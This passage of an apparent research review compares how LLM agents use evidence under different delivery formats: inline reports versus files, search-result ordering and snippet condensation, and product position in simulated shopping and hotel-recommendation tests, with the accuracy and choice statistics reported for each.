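where *u* is the share of answers that were correct although the agent never saw the value, mostly guesses at the nearest option. The table gives the three rates as percentages, along with the share of runs in which the agent read no part of the report.

| Model | Delivery | Skipped the report | Computed | Saw | Answered |
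|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Contents | 10.5 | 86.9 | 98.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Inline | 0 | 73.7 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| | Contents | 41.8 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Inline | 0 | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| | Contents | 60.3 | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | Inline | 0 | 52.6 | 98.6 | 94.4 |
| | Contents | 53.0 | 54.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 |

For GPT-5.2, the product of the three rates falls from about 60% inline to 47% with the table of contents. The drop is almost entirely because the model saw the right value less often and used it less often when it did see it. Its simulations produced that value about as often as before.

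The GPT models usually answered from their own files, a habit the paper calls evidence substitution. This did the most harm when rounding a number gave the right option but cutting off its extra digits gave a wrong one. In these cases, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option 26 times out of 35, GPT-5.1 19 out of 27 and GPT-5.4 15 out of 31. In all 60 wrong answers, the number came from the agent's own files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also read its own files in 63% of runs, but it made this mistake only once in 35 cases.

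Dropped digits explain most of GPT-5.2's loss but little of GPT-5.1's. If every answer affected by dropped digits counted as correct, GPT-5.2's deficit in these runs would shrink from 8.4 to 2.8 points and GPT-5.1's from 10.8 to 8.5. GPT-5.1's own file sometimes held a different quantity from the one in the question, so the model never saw the value it had computed. GPT-5.1 also declined to choose an option in 6.1% of runs with the table of contents, compared with 1.9% of inline runs, where it tended to guess.

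### Which models lost accuracy

Across all runs and all 158 questions, two of the five models did clearly worse with the table of contents than inline.

| Model | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.6 | −3.8 to +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.5 | −3.8 to +3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 | −5.5 to +5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7.9 | −14.9 to −0.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | −11.3 | −18.0 to −4.9 |

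After a correction for testing five models, only GPT-5.1's loss is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 had similar losses with keyword search. With the table of contents, the three GPT models used only 6–13% fewer input tokens.

This comparison is flawed because the prompts also differed. The researchers told the inline agents to read files only if they needed to, but told the other agents that they had to. To correct for this, they stopped GPT-5.2 just after its first successful simulation on 131 questions, then continued each run both inline and with the table of contents, using the same prompt and allowing no further simulations. Over three repeats, accuracy was 71.2% inline and 61.8% with the table of contents, a loss of 9.4 points (interval 4.6 to 14.5). The loss was about as large on the 115 reports short enough to fit inline, so it did not depend on the harness cutting anything.

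GPT-5.4 skipped the report in 42% of runs and lost accuracy as a result, but it also computed the right value more often with the table of contents. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the problem isn't visible in its average accuracy, which stayed stable.

Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026), in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, had earlier found similar losses on the original 200 questions and concluded that weaker models could not find their way around a structured report. The later traces contradict this for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which mostly did not open the report. Of 30 losses that the researchers read by hand, only one involved the wrong section. Gemini 3 Flash does seem to have had trouble navigating the report. It used up all 24 steps without answering in 80 of 158 runs, compared with 33 when the report was inline.

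### Naming the right file

Agents might lose accuracy because they read the wrong file or because they round badly, so Zhang and colleagues tested an instruction for each problem. The first told agents that the report's values were authoritative and that they should not answer from their own files. The second explained how to round and told agents not to cut off digits. A hybrid version gave no instruction, but delivered the report inline if it fitted within 100,000 characters and as a table of contents otherwise.

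| Model | Change | Skipped the report | Answered with the value, once seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 57.0% | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| | Rounding advice | 55.1% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| | Report named | 0% | 98.8% | 66.8% |
| | Hybrid | 5.3% | 94.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 48.7% | 89.3% | 53.8% |
| | Rounding advice | 45.9% | 81.8% | 56.6% |
| | Report named | 1.6% | 99.2% | 61.7% |
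| | Hybrid | 1.1% | 98.5% | 61.8% |

Rounding advice did not consistently help. The two models still picked the cut-off number in 31 of 44 cases where it matched a wrong option. Naming the report almost eliminated skipping and brought GPT-5.2 back to its inline accuracy, though GPT-5.1 stayed about five points below its own. GPT-5.4 rose to 81.6%, about eight points above its average both inline and with the table of contents.

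The successful instruction pointed agents to a file and gave them a reason to distrust the files they created themselves. With it, GPT-5.4 created such files in 4% of runs, down from 83%. This change may matter as much as opening the report, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered correctly in only 3 of 12 runs when they had both the report's value and a misleading longer number in view. The researchers tried only one wording, so they cannot tell which part of it worked.

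The harm from evidence substitution also depends on the task. When GPT-5.4 had to supply a number without answer options, it skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions, and 87 of those answers had more digits than the report prints. The grading allowed for small differences, so the extra digits did no harm. The large losses come from questions where one digit separates a right answer from a wrong one. All the GPT models in the experiment predate the GPT-6 series, and the researchers ran them at default settings, so evidence substitution may be less common in newer models or with more reasoning.

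### Other material that agents leave unopened

The PHREEQC agents had another copy of the answer, but the search agents in *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) saw only five short snippets per search unless they called a second tool to read a full passage. GPT-5 mini, set to minimal reasoning, often answered without reading any passage. Roh and Han added a rule that rejected such answers and told the agent to read a passage first.

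On questions where the model had skipped reading, the rule raised accuracy by 14.9 to 19.9 points across three sets of questions. Over all questions, the gain was 3.2 to 9.4 points. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempt the agent gets after a rejection, since putting the same passages into the context without a read call produced less than half the gain.

Fan and colleagues tested a harness that saved old tool results to files once the conversation grew long, leaving a short placeholder and a tool for retrieving the text. In 36 of the 64 settings with this feature, no agent used the retrieval tool. Saving the results did not improve accuracy over deleting them. Agents had already read these results once and could often run the original tool again, so ignoring the saved copy is less of a mistake than ignoring a report they have never opened.

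### Search results and database schemas

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared giving agents search results inline with saving the results to a file. Agents answered 116 questions about long chat histories, using either keyword search or vector search, which looks for passages with a similar meaning. The table shows percentage accuracy, first with inline results and then with results from a file. Chronos is the researchers' own harness, and the others are the model companies' coding agents.

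| Model | Harness | Keyword search | Vector search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chronos | 93.1 → 80.2 | 83.6 → 81.9 |
| | Claude Code | 76.7 → 68.1 | 75.0 → 79.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chronos | 83.6 → 83.6 | 76.7 → 81.9 |
| | Claude Code | 55.2 → 37.1 | 44.0 → 32.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Chronos | 89.7 → 87.1 | 81.9 → 75.0 |
| | Codex | 93.1 → 55.2 | 75.9 → 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chronos | 91.4 → 79.3 | 82.8 → 76.7 |
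| | Gemini CLI | 81.9 → 81.0 | 75.0 → 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Chronos | 86.2 → 85.3 | 62.9 → 72.4 |
| | Gemini CLI | 87.1 → 68.1 | 67.2 → 74.1 |

File delivery lowered accuracy in nine of ten cases with keyword search, and in five of ten with vector search, where it raised accuracy in the other five. The harness mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.4 lost 2.6 points in Chronos and 37.9 in Codex. Chronos starts every run by giving the agent 15 search results, so an agent that opened no files could still use those.

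However, individual rows in the table are unreliable. A second experiment in the same paper also used inline keyword search over the complete histories, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81.9% in Claude Code instead of 55.2%. Sen and colleagues do not explain this gap, which is larger than most of the effects in the table. They suggest that some agents fail at the extra work of opening a file and using its contents, but they did not trace individual runs to check.

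File delivery did less harm with database schemas, which describe the tables in a database. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* tested how well models wrote database queries with the schema either in the prompt or in files they could search. Files raised average accuracy by 2.7 points for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but lowered it by 7.7 points for open models. Most of that drop came from Qwen3-32B, which lost 21.9 points, and Llama 4 Maverick, which lost 13.9, while Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout hardly changed. Part of the difference may come from how well each model has learned to use search tools.

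The whole schema was only about 6,000 tokens, so it would have fitted easily in any of the prompts. A schema of 10,000 tables might not fit. For databases of that size, the study split the schema into files of about 250 tables each, and Claude models still found the right tables in most cases. The study did not test whether they could then write correct queries.

### When file delivery helps

Saving material to files helps most clearly when the material is far larger than the context window. In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex collections of text as files and compared it with the same model, GPT-5, reading the text in its prompt.

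| Benchmark | Tokens | Files | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3 trillion | 56.0 | 27.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 750 million | 88.5 | 20.0 |
| Oolong-Synthetic | 536,000 | 71.8 | 59.2 |
| Oolong-Real | 385,000 | 33.7 | 22.5 |
| LongBench-v2 | 188,000 | 61.5 | 61.0 |

The top two rows exaggerate the benefit of files, because the prompt held only a random sample of 100,000 tokens. A search agent that could retrieve documents is a fairer comparison, and it scored 49.0 and 72.5 on those two benchmarks. On the shortest benchmark, files and the prompt gave about equal scores.

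Codex also scored higher on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus when each document was a separate file (89%) than when a single file held them all (83%). With separate files, it searched less and read specific ranges of lines about seven times as often.

Files can also help with text that fits in the context window. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, stored long inputs as files and compared the results with putting the full input in the window. Across seven benchmarks, using files changed accuracy by −0.4 to +40.0 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some inputs were longer than Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens, which would put its full-input version at a disadvantage. That explains much less of the gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose window holds just over a million tokens.

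The agents with files could also use command-line tools, so some of the improvement may come from searching and processing text with programs. They needed to read so little of the documents that their conversations hardly grew as the documents got longer. Belcak and colleagues estimate that this made the runs at least four times cheaper.

These gains are compatible with the PHREEQC losses. In the long-document tests, the files were the agent's only source for the text, and the prompt included instructions for reading them selectively. The PHREEQC agents had a second file that seemed to answer the question just as well, and until the researchers named the report, they had no guidance on which file to trust.

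## Search results: what changes when the first result changes

Search engines rank their results, which gives agents some guidance on which source to trust. An agent usually receives a list of titles and snippets (short extracts from each page) and decides which pages to open in full. The first result can affect the answer by changing which pages the agent opens or how much weight it gives to what it has read.

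### The same three documents in two orders

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on 200 small collections of invented documents, so that no model could answer from memory. In one collection, the question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents gave the right answer, Ines Ashdown. Two gave a wrong answer, Maren Morrow, and 15 were irrelevant. Most documents were a sentence or two long.

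The first page of results always held the same three documents. Two each gave a different name, and the third was irrelevant. The researchers ran every question twice, swapping only the positions of the two naming documents between runs. Each result had a title and a nine-word snippet, such as "the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003 was directed by Ines". The agent could make three tool calls, each to run a search or open a document, and then had to answer.

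The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often agents gave the wrong name when the wrong document came first. As a control, the researchers put the full text of all five relevant documents in the prompt and changed which came first. The last column gives the share of search trials in which the agent declined to choose a name.

| Model | Effect during search | Effect with full texts | Declined to choose |
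|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

The effect is statistically significant for every model except Fable 5, which returned 74 empty responses in 400 trials. GLM-5's effect is small mostly because it rarely answered. When the wrong document came first, it chose a name in only about 17 trials, and nearly all of those answers were wrong.

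Xiao and Yu conclude that order matters more when agents search than when they receive all the evidence at once. But the control also changed the balance of evidence. An agent that searches once and opens both documents has used its three calls and has one source for each name. In the control, it has all five documents, with three supporting one name and two the other. The documents' wording is little help in breaking the one-to-one tie, since Haiku 4.5 could tell the two kinds apart only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Declining to choose is reasonable in such a tie, and the order effect may be missing from the control as much because of the extra documents as because of the full text.

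### Errors before and after opening the right document

The next table covers the trials in which the wrong document came first and splits them by whether the agent opened the right one. It leaves out Fable 5 because of the missing responses.

| Model | Trials, right document opened | Wrong answers | Trials, right document not opened | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 193 | 69% | 7 | 29% |
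| MiniMax M2.5 | 181 | 66% | 19 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 198 | 41% | 2 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 165 | 34% | 35 | 51% |
| Qwen3-Next | 159 | 22% | 41 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 190 | 16% | 10 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175 | 12% | 24 | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 192 | 4% | 8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | 0% | 142 | 43% |

Opus 5 opened the right document in only 58 of 200 trials, and it never gave the wrong name after doing so. In the other 142 trials, it gave the wrong name 61 times (43%). In a later check, eight of those 61 answers turned out to mention the wrong name without choosing it. Excluding them would lower the rate to 37%.

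Most other models made many of their errors after opening the right document. Multiplying out the table gives about 670 wrong answers across the nine models, and about 72% came after the agent had opened the right document. The share is almost 100% for the two GPT-5.6 models, about half for Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-Next and GLM-5, and zero for Opus 5. For Sonnet 4.6 it is about three quarters. Xiao and Yu class Sonnet 4.6 among the models that go wrong by not opening the document, because it was wrong in every trial where it didn't open it, but there were only ten such trials.

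Order does not explain all of these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 gave the wrong name in about 22% of trials even when the right document came first. The other seven models did so in less than 10% of trials.

The split is also imprecise, because snippets often revealed the first name of the person in the document. An agent that left the right document unopened had usually seen a hint of the other answer, so some of Opus 5's errors may come from how it weighed two snippets. The agents also chose what to open, so the table does not show what would have happened if they had opened something else.

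An earlier version of the experiment gives better evidence about Opus 5. It enforced the three-call limit only between turns, so an agent could exceed the limit by opening several documents at once. The order effect for Opus 5 was 7 points in that version and 36 points once the limit applied to every call. For MiniMax, it barely changed, from 45 points to 44. Opus 5 seems to be misled mainly when it cannot check everything, while MiniMax is misled either way.

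In this test, first-result bias comes mostly from how agents weigh what they have read, with Opus 5 as the clear exception. Much of that weighting is tie-breaking, which is less worrying than preferring a weak source to a strong one.

Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments gave agents sources of unequal quality. Firsthand records from the time supported the right answer, and later records supported the wrong one. When the user suggested the wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 45% of the trials in which it opened a record supporting the right one, while Opus 5 never did. Telling MiniMax to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis made it open such records 7 points more often but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points. The same instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points, although GLM-5 opened these records hardly more often.

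The user's suggestion could also change which documents appeared on the first page. GPT-5.6 Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. At least one document supporting the right answer appeared in its results in 21% of trials, down from 76%, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. The search tool matched keywords, so a query with the wrong name tended to return documents about the wrong person. A search engine that matches meaning might return more evidence against the suggestion.

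### People and Google's ranking

People also favour the first result. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked the eye movements of college students as they used Google. One group saw the normal results, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse order. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the snippets there were less relevant. They examined the altered pages more carefully but were less successful at the tasks.

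Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 German students (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). The table shows what happened to Google's original top result.

| Order of results | Position of Google's top result | Share of first clicks | Time spent viewing the results page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1st | about 80% | 16.5 seconds |
| Top two swapped | 2nd | about 55% | 23.4 seconds |
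| Reversed | 10th | about 50% | 37.6 seconds |

Moving the best result down one place reduced its share of clicks by about 25 percentage points, but it still got half of the first clicks when it was at the bottom of the page. Position influenced what the students looked at more than relevance did, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. This differs from the 2007 finding. The sample was small, and most of the students were taking courses related to library and information management, so they may have been unusually good at judging search results.

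The 25 points are not directly comparable with the agents' results, because one experiment counted clicks and the other counted wrong answers. The causes also partly differ. A person can miss the tenth result by not looking that far down, whereas a harness gives the model every snippet on the page, though the model can still overlook one.

Favouring the first result becomes a problem when the ranking is poor or someone has manipulated it.

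### Passages lost when a page is condensed

Xiao and Yu's documents were too short to need cutting. Ordinary web pages are much longer, so many search tools return only selected passages. In *Programmatic Search Agents*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured what one such tool left out. For each query, the tool retrieved up to 20 pages, kept the best ten and used a small model to select one passage from each. If a page contained two useful passages, the agent could receive only one per search.

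Across 92 difficult questions, the researchers identified 370 passages that supported an answer or established a fact in the question. All of them had reached the tool's final selection step. The tool delivered 41% of them the first time they were available and another 16% in later searches. It never delivered the remaining 43%.

To test whether the omissions mattered, Qian and colleagues replayed searches up to the first point where the tool had left out a useful passage. They then continued each search twice, once with the original results and once with a useful passage replacing another passage from the same page.

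| What the original results contained | Searches tested | Correct, original results | Correct, passage replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful passage | 30 | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Some useful passages | 25 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

In the 30 searches where the tool had delivered nothing useful, the replacement reduced the average number of further search steps from 10.7 to 3.9. The number of steps fell in both groups of questions in the study. The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker, because the whole gain was five extra correct answers, all in one group. In the kernel-trace experiment, too, missing text clearly created more work, but the effect on accuracy was less certain.

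Condensing does more harm when the agent has to judge a page as a whole. In *Needle in the Web*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked agents to find a single web page that matched three vague clues. One agent, Search-R1, received only the parts of each page that overlapped with the search snippet. It sometimes did not choose the correct page even though that page was in its results. The snippet might match one clue while the evidence for the other two was in parts of the page the agent never received.

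### Answers visible in the snippets

An agent sometimes gets a question wrong even when a search snippet contains the answer. Selvam and Ghosh (*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.4 on the same 100 difficult questions with each of three commercial search services. Each search returned up to ten results, and the agent could open any of them. A second model judged whether each result contained enough evidence for the correct answer.

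| Questions out of 100 | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Enough evidence in a snippet | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Agent opened a page with such a snippet | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Enough evidence in the first result of the first search | 5 | 9 | 2 |

Across the three services, a snippet contained enough evidence in 62 cases. The agent answered 30 of them correctly. It opened a page with such a snippet in only nine cases. It answered 25 of the other 53 correctly, so opening the page is not always necessary, but doing so might have helped in some of the 28 it got wrong.

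Selvam and Ghosh also give a much higher count, based on matching text. For 166 of the 224 wrong answers, the text of the correct answer appeared somewhere in the material the agent received, but this includes cases where a short answer such as "5" appeared in an unrelated sentence.

One question asked how many times the singer Blake Shelton won as a coach on the television show *The Voice* between 2015 and 2023. One snippet from Brave listed the winning seasons in that period, but others mentioned his nine wins overall. The agent answered nine, the overall total, without opening a page. Another question asked about a *continuous* border. The first result was about Canada and the United States, while lower snippets included the word "continuous" and named Kazakhstan and Russia. The agent followed the first, more general description and answered incorrectly. This looks like first-result bias,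 but the researchers did not reorder the results to check.

The agent's accuracy was similar with all three services, but the questions it got right differed. It answered 44 questions correctly with at least one service but only ten with all three. Some of this variation would probably also appear between repeated runs with a single service, but Selvam and Ghosh did not measure that.

### Putting the right page first

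In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested how much it helps to put the right page first in the search results. They used two open models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen3.5, on about 25 questions each. The agents searched roughly 100,000 documents, saw a title and a 500-character preview for each result, and had 20 rounds of tool use. In one version, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search, and in another they put the decisive passages directly into the context window. They ran each version with and without a wrong answer from the same model earlier in the conversation, so the table gives ranges.

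| | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a decisive source, normal search | 8–19% | 24–32% |
| Opened a decisive source, answer page first | 38–46% | 36–40% |
| Gain in accuracy, answer page first | +10.0 points | +22.0 points |
| Gain in accuracy, passages in context | +26.0 points | +57.1 points |

The agents were more likely to open a decisive source when it was ranked first, but they still didn't open it more than half the time. The questions require several steps of research, so an agent on its first search may not yet know enough to recognise the page as useful. Xiao and Yu's questions needed only one fact, which the snippet partly revealed.

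Getting the text into the context window mattered more in these longer searches. With the passages in context, Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs, about the same rate as when it had the passages and no search tool. Almost all of its errors in normal search therefore came from failing to find or open the right page. Most models showed the opposite pattern in Xiao and Yu's test, where the right document was always on the first page and took one call to open. The split between errors in opening the evidence and errors in weighing it depends on how hard the evidence is to reach.

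Longer lists of results did not measurably improve accuracy. When Pagadala and colleagues returned 20 results per search instead of five, the share of answer-containing pages that appeared in agents' search results rose by 8.6 points. But agents opened these pages no more often, and accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

### Searching on with the answer in context

Nemotron also failed in many runs after receiving the decisive passages. In 19 of 51 runs, it kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit and then returned no answer, even when the harness removed the search tool and asked for one. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where the scoring program could read its answer. The program also rejected four correct answers because they had bold formatting.

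Given the same passages and no search tool, Nemotron answered 89% of the questions correctly. It could therefore interpret the evidence, and most of the drop in accuracy came from failing to stop and answer.

An earlier statement in the conversation can also outweigh text the model has read. In a larger test without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that contained the answer. Nemotron answered 73% of its questions correctly when the conversation contained no earlier answer, 57% when it included Nemotron's own wrong answer, stated confidently, and 40% when a user insisted on that wrong answer. The other three models lost at most two points when the conversation included their own wrong answers. When the user insisted, gpt-oss-120b lost almost 13 points, but it declined to answer more often than it repeated the user's claim.

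## Product lists: how position affects what shopping agents buy

Most of the search questions had one right answer, so a position effect appeared as extra errors. When someone asks an agent to buy a good mousepad, several products on the page may suit them equally well. Researchers who study shopping agents therefore measure how often an agent chooses each product, and whether that rate changes when the product is in a different position.

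### Eight products in a grid

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator). Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, with their prices, ratings and review counts. The agent received a screenshot of the whole page, so it had nothing else to open. The researchers told it to buy something that would suit a typical person.

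The researchers used real Amazon listings from eight categories, ranging from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 scenarios for each. In every scenario they shuffled the products, so position had no connection with quality. They also changed the prices, ratings and review counts at random, and randomly assigned three kinds of badge: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a warning that few items were left. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without extended reasoning.

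### From coefficients to choices

To separate the effect of position from everything else, Allouah and colleagues used a conditional logit model, which economists use to estimate how each feature of an option affects the chance that someone chooses it. The model gives each product a score:

$$
V=\beta_{\text{row}}+\beta_{\text{column}}+\beta_{\text{badge}}+\beta_{\text{price}}\ln(\text{price})+\beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}+\beta_{\text{reviews}}\ln(\text{reviews})+\theta
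$$

Each β is a coefficient estimated from the agent's choices, and θ is the appeal of the product itself, such as its brand. The chance that the agent chooses product *j* is

$$
P_j=\frac{e^{V_j}}{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}+\dots+e^{V_8}}
$$

Only differences between scores matter, so the bottom row and the fourth column are set to zero as baselines. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score. The first column subtracts 0.297, the second adds 0.557 and the third adds 0.416.

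If all eight products are identical, everything except position cancels out. A product at the bottom right has a score of 0, and $e^0=1$. At the top left, the score is 1.224 − 0.297 = 0.927, and $e^{0.927}=2.53$. In the second column of the top row, it is 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781, and $e^{1.781}=5.94$. The eight values add up to 22.02, so the three chances are

$$
\frac{1}{22.02}=4.5\%,\qquad \frac{2.53}{22.02}=11.5\%,\qquad \frac{5.94}{22.02}=27.0\%
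$$

An agent that ignored position would choose each product 12.5% of the time. The table shows the same calculation, in percent, for all three models.

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11.5 | 27.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| | Bottom | 3.4 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37.4 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| | Bottom | 13.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
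| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13.1 | 8.1 | 20.1 | 17.1 |
| | Bottom | 9.3 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 12.1 |

All three models favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two, so a shop could not pick one best position for every agent.

These percentages come from pages of varied products, and the formula predicts poorly when the products are identical. In a separate test, the researchers showed eight copies of one product, with one priced 1% lower. The formula predicts that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the cheaper copy about 13% of the time, but the model chose it 99.5% of the time. With nothing else to distinguish the products, it almost always chose by price, even though such a small difference would hardly matter among different brands.

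### Updates that change the favourite position

During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview version slightly favoured the bottom row. With identical products, it would have chosen from the top row 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the official release. Sales also shifted between products. One Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, although neither its listing nor its competitors had changed.

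Gemini's preference also changed under the same version name. Between early August and late September 2025, the top row's estimated share rose from 59% to 66%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed about the same.

Sellers can also influence agents through wording. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. This raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent, though three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference.

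### The same products as a JSON list

An agent that shops through an API receives no screenshot. The researchers repeated the experiment with the eight products in a plain JSON list, much like an ordinary tool result. Based on their coefficients, an agent would choose each of eight identical products with the following probabilities, in percent.

| Position in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
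|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 11.3 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.4 | 10.5 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 9.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was most likely to choose the third product, which had about twice the odds of the last one. The effect of position therefore doesn't depend on how a model reads an image. It also doesn't follow the U-shaped curve from the 2023 document experiment, since the last position had no advantage for any of the three models and was the worst position for Claude Sonnet 4.

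### Telling the agent to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues tried instructing the agent not to be influenced by position. In another version, they also told it that the user was price-sensitive. The table shows the share of choices that would come from the top row of the grid if the products were identical.

| Model | Original prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
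|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 60% | 45% |

The instruction to ignore position had little effect. The paper reports no significant change for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, although its standard errors suggest that Claude's small decrease was more than chance. In the JSON list, the instruction reduced GPT-4.1's preference for the first product by about a third but barely changed Claude's.

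Giving the agent a preference to act on worked better. The researchers express the value of the top row as the price increase that would cancel it out, which follows from dividing the row coefficient by the price coefficient:

$$
\text{price multiple}=e^{\beta_{\text{row}}/(-\beta_{\text{price}})}
$$

With the original prompt, this gives $e^{1.250/1.740}=2.05$ for Claude Sonnet 4 in September, so a product in the top row could cost about twice as much and sell equally well. For a price-sensitive user, the same calculation gives $e^{0.602/5.644}=1.11$, so the product could cost only 11% more. For GPT-4.1, the equivalent price increase fell from 97% to 7%.

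The doubling is an extrapolation, because only about 1% of the random price changes in the experiment were that large. But even a much smaller effect would cost buyers money, since the agent would pass over cheaper or better-rated products further down the page.

### Position as a tie-breaker

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the value of a position directly in *A Cue's Hidden Price* and got a much lower figure. They showed models two matching products and raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time. When the two products were identical and cost the same, every model almost always chose the first.

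A small price difference was usually enough to offset that preference. For models whose choices depended on price, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, whose choices hardly depended on price.

The gap between 3.2% and a doubling of the price probably comes from how easy the products were to compare. Buecheler and colleagues' products differed only in price, so the cheaper one was plainly the better buy. The products in ACES also differed in brand, rating and number of reviews, so an agent could justify buying any of several. When ACES used products that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, the result was similar to Buecheler and colleagues'.

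Buecheler and colleagues also added selling points to one of the two products, such as "Recommended by audio experts." Across all these trials, GPT-4o chose the first product 56% of the time. It relied more on order when the selling point had little effect, choosing the first product about 65% of the time.

Averaging can hide a strong preference for the first position. If researchers show every pair of products in both orders and the agent always picks the one listed first, each product wins half the time, and the agent appears indifferent between them.

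### Hotels, songs and films

More recent tests in which models choose from a list have mostly found smaller effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to recommend one of five invented hotels. Each model made 3,024 choices in the main test. The researchers randomly varied each hotel's position, price, guest rating and five other features.

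| Change | Effect on the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points |
| Price of $249 a night instead of $129 | −30.0 points |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 points |
| Second place instead of first | −2.1 points |
| Fifth place instead of first | −3.7 points |

Position had almost no effect on what most of the models chose, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash the first hotel had an advantage of about 26 points. If that figure also compares first place with fifth, Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for more than half of the average drop, and the average drop for the other 11 models is less than 2 points.

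Being listed first affected the models' choices as much as a price cut of $11.70 a night. The models gave position as a reason in at most 0.7% of their explanations. They did name other features that had influenced them, so a traveller who read the explanation would not learn that the order had mattered too.

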